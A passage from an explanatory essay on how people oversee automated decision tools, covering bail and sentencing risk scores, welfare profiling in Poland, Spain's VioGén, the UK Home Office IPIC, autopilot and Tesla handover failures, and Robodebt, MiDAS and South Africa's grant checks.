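Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge requires money bail. Suppose also that the judge's loss is 1 if the defendant stays in jail and 3 if the judge is blamed for a bad release. Requiring money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 and releasing him has an expected loss of 0.6, so the judge requires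 money bail. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and the loss from blame falls to 2, the expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.4, so the judge releases him even though the predicted chance of misconduct is still 20%.

The data fit this account, but they may fit others too. Kentucky's recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. A software company's recommendation would not have that authority. There is some evidence that even mistaken official recommendations influence decisions. Albright cites a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl, who found that when somebody miscalculated a range under sentencing guidelines, the sentence tended to shift in the same direction as the mistake.

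Albright's 15 points are an average over the two years after the law, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the effect lasted or faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without money bail rose by a similar amount, 13 percentage points, in the months after Kentucky made the scores mandatory. It also argues that risk scores have achieved little, partly because judges seem to disregard the recommendations, but that claim is about American courts in general.

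### Virginia: a tick that judges often ignored

Virginia introduced its score for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines suggested jail or prison. A ticked box recommended diversion, which meant probation or a similar penalty, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison.

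Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the threshold, who got the tick, with nearly identical defendants just above it. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the tick made a difference in borderline cases, but judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert. One judge compared using the score to going to psychics, and in a survey of the state's judges, only half said they always or almost always considered it.

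The policy did not reduce the use of jail and prison overall. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a tick as advice too, giving harsher sentences to people with higher scores, which cancelled out the leniency towards people with lower ones. There was also no robust sign that reoffending fell. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reached the same conclusions about incarceration and public safety.

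A separate score for sex offenders had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, and defendants just above the lowest threshold did get longer sentences than those just below it. But for people convicted of rape, the group in which Stevenson and Doleac could measure the overall effect, sentences fell by roughly 24% after the score was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score makes leniency easier to defend if the person offends again, an explanation similar to Albright's account of Kentucky.

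Virginia's judges relied on the nonviolent score less over time. The gap in sentences at the threshold was widest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the effects of novelty and training wore off, or that judges tried the score and didn't find it useful. The second explanation is plausible, since even a more sophisticated score that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

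The Virginia score formally remained advice throughout, but in practice it came to have less influence on decisions, the opposite of what a simple account of gradually increasing automation would predict. Still, a judge who ignores a score has not necessarily checked it. Many felony sentences in Virginia come from plea deals, which prosecutors negotiate already knowing the score, and some of the departures may reflect a bargain more than anyone's reassessment of the risk.

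### Who got the benefit of a departure

The departures in Virginia varied with the defendant's age. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the risk score, while five or more past spells in jail or prison add only 9. But judges have traditionally regarded youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime.

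The introduction of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Such departures may or may not make decisions more accurate, but many of these judges probably departed because they disagreed with the policy of locking people up for being young, rather than to predict better. The tick-box had no place to record that reason.

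Judges could still divert people whose scores were too high for a tick, but they were about 3 percentage points less likely to do so for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by roughly 17% relative to white defendants', partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges made fewer exceptions for them. Stevenson and Doleac call this result exploratory because those courts may differ from others in more than their response to the score.

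Kentucky may have had a similar problem. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. Stevenson and Doleac reviewed the early research on bail and attributed most of the growth in racial gaps to regional differences in how much judges used the scores. Under that explanation, Black defendants as a group fare worse even if each judge treats similar defendants alike.

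Judges' reliance on a score can also change around elections. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, just before the vote, bail judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Some judges use a score to justify a decision they have other reasons to make. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a researcher interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive conditions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

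## Decisions that stand unless a person objects

Judges in Kentucky had to make an order, and judges in Virginia had to pass a sentence, whatever the tool's score. An organisation can instead let the tool's output take effect if the official does nothing, even though she may have the same powers as before.

### What happens when nobody acts

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What it takes to stop a mistake |
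|---|---|---|
| Action after approval | The action waits | Not saying yes |
| Action after a veto period | The action goes ahead when the period ends | Noticing the case and objecting in time |
| Continuous machine control under human watch | The machine carries on, and an error may grow | Noticing the error and taking over while events are moving |

Suppose the benefits office again has 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Officials read 700 of the files, chosen roughly at random, and spot four in five of the wrong recommendations they read. They see about 35 wrong ones, stop 28 and let 7 through. If the program needs approval, the other 300 claims stay in the queue and only those 7 mistakes take effect. If its recommendations stand unless an official objects, the 15 wrong ones in the unread files take effect too, for a total of 22.

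Waiting also harms the 300 claimants who have no answer, most of whom are probably owed money. Requiring approval is a safeguard only if the organisation will tolerate a backlog. A manager under pressure to clear the queue may tell officials to hurry, and if they approve the last 300 claims unread, the office makes the same 22 mistakes as under a veto.

The two arrangements also leave different records. An approval shows that somebody at least clicked a button, but when a veto period runs out, the file looks the same whether the official read the decision and agreed with it or never saw it.

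Real systems rarely match one row of the table exactly. In Poland and Spain, an official took part in every case, but the computer's classification stood unless the official changed it. Britain's Home Office asks caseworkers to accept or reject each recommendation, but makes rejecting it more work.

### Poland: three profiles for the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting everyone registered as unemployed into three "profiles of assistance". People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training or subsidised work. People in profile I, which was for the most employable, had more limited options. People in profile III could get almost no help, because the special programmes reserved for them hardly existed.

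Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the software filled in eight of 24 questions from existing records, including age, sex and education. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked standard answers to the other 16. The software then added up hidden points and displayed a profile. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire, in case they gamed it, and nobody could appeal against the result.

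Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and a message in green reminded them that the system registered every change. According to labour ministry figures from 2015, they changed 0.58% of profiles. But 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so not knowing about the option can't be the main reason the rate was so low. A later figure, from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), is higher but still below 4%.

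The length of the interviews suggests that the checks were often superficial. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

However, counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they also chose the answers that went into the calculation. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work omitted homelessness. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address, and some made sure homeless people were placed in profile III regardless of their points. A counsellor who adjusts an answer before the software calculates the profile does not need to override it, and the ministry's count missed such adjustments.

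It is also unclear what would have made a profile wrong, because the ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job. A counsellor could disagree with a profile, but no later event could have shown which was right. The ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, gives the actual shares as 2%, 65% and 33%, so the group with the least help was far larger than planned.

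Poland's government abolished the profiling system in 2019 for a different reason. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the profiling used, instead of leaving this to a minister's regulation.

### Spain: a rating that police may only raise

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The system covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. An officer interviews the woman, checks other evidence and fills in a form about the assault, the aggressor and the victim's circumstances. The software weights the answers and assigns a risk level.

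Spain's Interior Ministry set the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). They describe the officer as the person who makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. But she may not lower the level, and she may raise it only if she finds signs of danger that the form does not capture. If she does nothing, the automatic level stands, and the police must immediately apply the protective measures attached to it.

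A one-way override makes sense if underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. But police time spent on a woman whose rating is too high is not available to anyone else. The protocol limits this loss by requiring a fresh assessment within 72 hours at the extreme level, seven days at high and 30 days at medium.

The best-known statistic about VioGén is that police keep the automatic level in 95% of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes it to officials, but the figure seems to be much older. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study, and Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit, credits a researcher named Zurita, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject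 in 2014. The ministry has since replaced the form and the protocol twice, in 2019 and 2025, so the 95% may still be right but is weak evidence about what officers do now.

Some of the ratings that stood were disastrous. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old woman near Seville, at negligible risk. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's clean record. About a month later her husband killed her. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police assessment but had relied partly on its rating.

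The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after an assessment, and found that 55 of them (56%) had been rated negligible or low risk. About 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 were in the lowest categories, so if the ratings were unrelated to homicide, roughly 83% of the women killed should have been in those categories too. The comparison is rough, because the deaths come from earlier years. It suggests that the ratings identify some of the danger, but also that an officer trying to find the remaining victims would have to search among some 76,000 women, very few of whom will be killed.

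Repeat assaults are a better test of VioGén because they are far more common. A 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of the system and his team, reported by AlgorithmWatch, measured its accuracy by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that led to a new assault has a higher score than one that did not. VioGén got between 0.66 and 0.8, on a scale where a coin toss would get 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The ministry adds that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Some of that fall may be due to better protection or changes in who reports, rather than the ratings.

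The ministry launched a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and the 2025 protocol took effect in the middle of that year. The protocol abolished the lowest rating, "no risk appreciated", partly because some women with that rating were later seriously assaulted. Four levels remain, and the lowest is now "low". In March 2026 the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), still described the rating as the way to grade police protection.

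### The Home Office: a reason for no, none for yes

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to help immigration enforcement staff decide which cases to work on and what to do with them. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from documents that Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained through freedom of information requests and publicised in 2024.

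The Home Office's IPIC tool makes recommendations on people's cases, which a caseworker can accept or reject. Only a rejection requires a written explanation. Privacy International argued that this encourages rubber-stamping. The Home Office replied that IPIC applies fixed rules to organise work and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. Both accounts could be true, because a caseworker can review a recommendation without examining it closely.

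Requiring written reasons for overrides deters careless ones and could help the designers find faults in the tool. But when officials must give reasons only for disagreeing, agreeing is the easiest way to get through their cases, even when they have doubts. An official who overrides the tool may also fear blame if she turns out to be wrong. The Home Office could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances.

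The rate at which caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations does not appear to be public. Even a complete count would miss some of the tool's influence, because a person whose case it places low in the queue may wait months without anyone deciding that she should. In 2025 Privacy International took its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

### How much an override rate can show

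A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that officials have stopped checking, as with the careful and hurried readers at the benefits office. In Poland, it may also mean that officials steer the result beforehand through the answers they enter.

The override rate does limit how many errors officials can have corrected. If they override a share *r* of a tool's outputs and a share *e* is wrong, they can have corrected at most *r*/*e* of the errors, and that many only if every override is right. At Poland's 0.58%, overrides could have corrected at most about 6% of the errors if one profile in ten was wrong, or all of them if only one in 200 was. At Spain's 5%, police could have corrected at most half the errors if one rating in ten was wrong, and fewer in practice because they can't correct a rating that is too high.

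Anyone defending a system with a very low override rate needs evidence that its error rate is also very low. Poland could not have supplied this evidence, because its profiles predicted nothing that could be checked. Spain can measure new assaults, but police protection makes the results hard to interpret. If a woman with a high rating gets a police guard and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked.

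### Autopilots and the wrong mode

An autopilot makes too many small corrections a minute for anyone to approve each one. The pilot instead chooses a mode, a setting that determines what the automation controls and how, and then watches. If the pilot does nothing, the automation carries on in that mode. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot thinks the automation is in one mode but it is in another.

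The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 is a clear example. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 accident report, the Boeing 777 was too high as it approached the runway in good weather. The pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode to come down faster, but it made the aircraft start to climb because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which can hold an aircraft's speed by adjusting engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were.

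The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the speed up. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, and the aircraft slowed far below its target of 137 knots. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer do so. The tail struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

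The automation had not broken down, but the pilots left the speed alone because they misunderstood what would happen if they did. The Board blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It also found that the complexity of the controls, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately, had contributed.

A decade earlier, the US Federal Aviation Administration had recommended in a design standard that automation keep users informed of its mode and intent. The 777's display did show the word HOLD, but a label helps only if somebody looks at it and knows what it implies. In the same standard, the agency warned that "user awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively" and required designers to give people an active part in the work at every level of automation. Experiments on people monitoring reliable machines support this warning.

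### Eight seconds on a motorway

Road accidents show the problem of late handover, when a person takes control with too little time to act. Despite its name, Tesla's Autopilot is only a level 2 system, which needs constant supervision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated why cars using it kept hitting stationary emergency and road maintenance vehicles.

In June 2022 the agency published an analysis of 16 such crashes. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 miles an hour a car covers about 250 metres in that time, usually enough to brake or change lanes. But on average Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the collision. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

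Most of these drivers had passed the car's attention test. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that stretch of driving. The test relied largely on force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while thinking about something else.

The agency chose these crashes because supervision had failed, so they can't show how often drivers take over in time. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to play a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether that was enough.

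Aviation has been more cautious about reducing supervision. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, which would let airlines fly long routes with fewer pilots. In a study published in 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The difficulties included the lone pilot becoming ill or drowsy, the loss of cross-checking between colleagues, and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In an emergency, a resting pilot might reach the controls quickly but still need several minutes to think clearly.

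### Taking over and reading a file

A pilot or driver may have to take over from an automated system within seconds, but an official reviewing a benefit claim can work more slowly. The claim does not change while she reads it, and an hour's delay does not make a wrong refusal worse. She can reread the file, telephone the claimant or ask a colleague. She mainly needs time, information and the authority to disagree.

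The driver has to know what is happening before he takes over. He has a few seconds to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not dealing with it, choose a response and carry it out. The right to override is of little use if he has not been following the road, and more detailed explanations wouldn't help much because he has no time to read them. A designer can help by keeping him involved throughout, making it obvious which mode the car is in, or building a system that can stop safely by itself if he does not respond.

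Evidence from cockpits and cars doesn't transfer directly to offices. A pilot may fail to intervene because there was too little time, but that is a less plausible explanation for an official who had five days. Still, in a veto period, as in a cockpit, the person isn't required to act in any particular case. An official who must approve each refusal is given the file, whereas one who may veto it has to choose to look. If the office wants the five days to work as a check, it has to give her a reason to open the file.

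## Fully automated decisions and how their errors spread

If the benefits office drops its five-day veto period, the program's refusals go straight to claimants and no official has a reason to open a file. Unless someone in the office checks a sample of the decisions, the first person who can notice a mistake is the claimant who gets the letter. Full automation suits some decisions, but systems in Australia, Michigan and South Africa show how much harm it can do before anyone stops it.

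### How one mistake becomes thousands

Suppose 60 of the office's 1,000 claims come from people with irregular hours, and 20 officials share the claims equally. If one official misreads the rule on irregular hours and wrongly refuses all of those claims he handles, about three people lose their support. If a programmer writes the same misreading into the program, all 60 people lose their support.

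The official's mistake is also easier to spot. A supervisor who compares similar claims will find 57 approved and three refused, and will probably ask why. The program refuses all 60, so the same comparison shows no differences. Organisations often buy automated systems for their consistency, but disagreement between officials is one way to discover a misreading.

Unusual cases are a separate problem. An official might question a file in which the claimant's wages come from a firm that closed two years ago, even though no rule tells her to check, but a program checks only what its designers thought of. This is Meehl's broken-leg problem again, except that no person reviews the case and could notice what the program missed.

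Automation does make errors easier to correct. Once the office finds the misreading, it can change one instruction and search its records for all 60 refusals, whereas it might never work out which claims a careless official got wrong. But somebody has to find the fault first, and the office has to be willing to fix it.

### Written rules and learned patterns

Some programs apply rules that people wrote, such as "refuse if savings exceed 10,000 dollars". Anyone who can read the rule can compare it with the law, and a court can strike down the rule for everyone at once. Mistakes come from the rule or the data, and they affect everyone who meets the rule's conditions.

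Other programs apply patterns that a computer found in past examples, so they contain no written rule for a lawyer to check. In 2021 French tax authorities tested software that looks for undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. Press reports put its margin of error at 30% and said it mistook solar panels for pools. Presumably the two looked alike in the features the software had learned to use.

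Learned mistakes repeat too, since the software may flag any house with similar panels. But the affected group has no clear boundary, so it is harder to find everyone who deserves a correction. Retraining the software to fix one group's results can also change the results for others. In France the damage was limited because the software only suggested which properties officials should check.

The Australian, Michigan and South African systems did their harm mainly with written rules, some of them simple enough to work through by hand.

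### Robodebt: 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, aimed to recover welfare overpayments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services already compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

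Under Robodebt, the tax office's record of a person's yearly pay was enough to create a debt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided this figure evenly among the fortnights of the year, because Australia assesses benefits by the fortnight. It then compared the average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain the difference, and it demanded repayment if they could not.

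The department also went back about five years instead of one, and it wanted the process to run entirely online with as little staff involvement as possible. It planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years. In September 2016, after a limited release to about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 notifications a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's report, which found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase.

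### How averaging invents income

For example, a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly tells the department that she earned nothing while on benefit. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages to 1,000 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging therefore gives her 13,000 dollars of income for the time she was on benefit, when she earned nothing.

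The real benefit rates were complicated, but suppose the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 200. The invented 1,000 dollars cuts her entitlement by 400 dollars, so the department calculates that it overpaid her by 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, a total of 5,200 dollars. Robodebt added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to 5,720 dollars, although she owes nothing.

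Averaging also understates her pay by 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she worked. The two errors do not cancel out, because she claimed no benefit in those fortnights and so gains nothing from the lower figure.

Suppose a man earns 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, claims benefit in 13 of them and declares no income. His yearly total is also 26,000 dollars, but he does owe the 5,200. No formula can distinguish him from the woman using only the yearly figure. The department needed a payslip or an employer's record to know which fortnights each had worked. If the woman's employer had reported her exact dates, averaging over those dates would have given the right answer, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

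People with uneven earnings, including many people on benefits, were thus the most likely to get a false debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, singles out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was satisfied in 2017 that the method of calculation had not changed. The Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* calls the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available" to the department. That fairly describes the arithmetic, but the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown whether a debt existed.

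### Silence as proof of debt

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to prove that they did not owe it money. If a recipient did nothing, the debt stood, whereas in the arrangements with a veto period, a decision goes through if an official does nothing.

In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people contacted the department. At that rate, 12,000 of the 20,000 notifications sent each week would have gone unanswered. Some people had moved house or no longer checked an old online account, and others did not understand what the department wanted. Some who did reply confirmed that the yearly total was correct, without knowing that the department would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

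People disputing a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The debt notices also did not explain how the debts were calculated. Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts* quotes a person whose debt of $3,154.11 was "remarkably precise" but who could not work out how the department had reached it, even after a freedom of information request. The woman in the example would spot the error immediately if her letter listed $1,000 of income for a fortnight when she had no job, but a letter with only the total gives her nothing specific to dispute.

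### What the lawyers knew, and what the government paid

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In February 2015 a briefing to ministers stated that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

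The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while that proposal was being prepared. It also found that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four other people.

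Some recipients won their cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions many tribunal decisions against averaging while the scheme was running. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. That November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's averaged debt unlawful. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government recovered only part of this, more than A$750 million from 381,000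 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based on averaging, and it settled a class action. The settlement fund was A$112 million, including costs, according to BTW Media. Divided among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each. News reports often value the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. The inquiry's evidence later led claimants to appeal against the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

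### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by automating findings of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made these findings without human review from October 2013 to August 2015.

According to the claimants' account in court records from a later lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS searched for differences between what workers and employers had reported. One method they described was to spread a worker's pay over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and was then unemployed for seven would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

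The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch in pay records or an unread message is weak evidence of intent. Michigan could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a person with a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

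The error rates from the state's reviews depend on which cases they cover. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that a review of some of them found 93% to be wrong. That rate applies only to the reviewed cases. GovTech reports that the agency admitted to about 20,000 false accusations in the period without human backup, which suggests that the review covered roughly 22,000 cases.

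A state audit produced a similar figure from appeals. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would exaggerate the problem, but the agency's review suggests the exaggeration was small.

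Many people never appealed. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice to those it accused in 2014, so they could miss the deadline to appeal. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed a class action for damages to proceed, and later that year the state agreed to settle it for $20 million.

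### South Africa: any deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. The grant is now worth 370 rand a month. The social security agency checked applicants automatically against government databases and asked their banks how much money had come into their accounts. Anyone who received more than 624 rand in a month failed the bank check.

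The bank check counted deposits as income regardless of what the money was for. If a man with no income received 700 rand from his sister to buy school shoes for her children, the check would count it as his income, and he would lose a grant worth about half that amount. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives temporary loans and money held for someone else as examples of deposits that the system should not have treated as regular income.

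Another fault was that the databases were out of date, so a person could appear in the records of the student aid scheme or the unemployment fund after leaving it. In January 2025, Judge Twala (2025) noted in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 research estimate that the system might wrongly reject 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The estimate was rough, based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs.

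Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations took effect in April 2022. The automated checks cannot account for the whole drop, because the same regulations cut the income threshold from 595 rand to 350 rand. The threshold rose to 624 rand only after another lawsuit.

The online form had no place for extra documents, and applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. The man with the school-shoe money therefore could not send a note from his sister at either stage. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

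The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of need available for such a large programme, and as a protection against fraud. Judge Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards, but found that these shut out eligible people and that the government had kept the bank check to save money. The judge struck down the online-only application, the ban on new evidence and both kinds of automated check, and interpreted "income" as money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments.

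The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people received the grant.

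### Would a person in the loop have helped?

| System | Rule | Data | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treated average pay as actual pay, which was unlawful | Yearly totals, often without dates of work | No explanation of the sum; some letters went to old addresses | Tribunals cancelled single debts while the scheme continued |
| MiDAS | Treated a mismatch or silence as fraud | Quarterly wages spread over weeks | Poor explanations; questionnaires in unused accounts | Some people missed the deadline because of poor notice |
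| South African grant | Counted any deposit as income | Outdated government records | Not a central issue in the case | No new evidence allowed |

The history of Robodebt suggests that adding a human would not have been enough to prevent its errors, although Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*, the first phase of Robodebt was manual. Officers handled the cases in 2015, but they too relied on unconfirmed tax figures to raise debts when people did not reply. An officer who applies the averaging rule to the woman in the example gets the same 5,200 dollars as the computer. People had been safer under the older system because officers had to find out what people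 had really earned. The department stopped doing that work before it automated the rest.

Michigan's figures also suggest that staff involvement had a limited benefit. The state reviewed about 28,000 further fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. That rate is much lower than 93%, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and almost half the reviewed findings were still wrong.

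In South Africa, a clerk could have recognised an outdated student record or asked what a deposit was for. But the government maintained that any deposit was income, so a clerk following instructions would still have refused the man whose deposit was for school shoes.

Some laws provide a right to human review. A reviewer with the time and authority to look into a case can correct its facts, but she can do little about an unlawful rule if she has to apply it. People in Australia, including the lawyers in 2014 and later the tribunal members, objected to the rule itself, but officials kept the lawyers' advice out of the Cabinet proposal, and the department carried on after the tribunals' decisions.

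The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. Money may be one of those causes, because an agency that gains financially from its own errors has less reason to look for them. Robodebt was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and every wrongly refused grant reduced South Africa's spending.

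## How reliance grows as a tool proves reliable

Managers deliberately removed the human checks from Robodebt and MiDAS. A check can also become less thorough while the manual still requires it. An official at a benefits office may read every file carefully when the program is new. If the first hundred recommendations all look right to her, she expects the next one to be right too and reads that file more quickly. She then notices fewer of the program's mistakes, so the program seems even more reliable.

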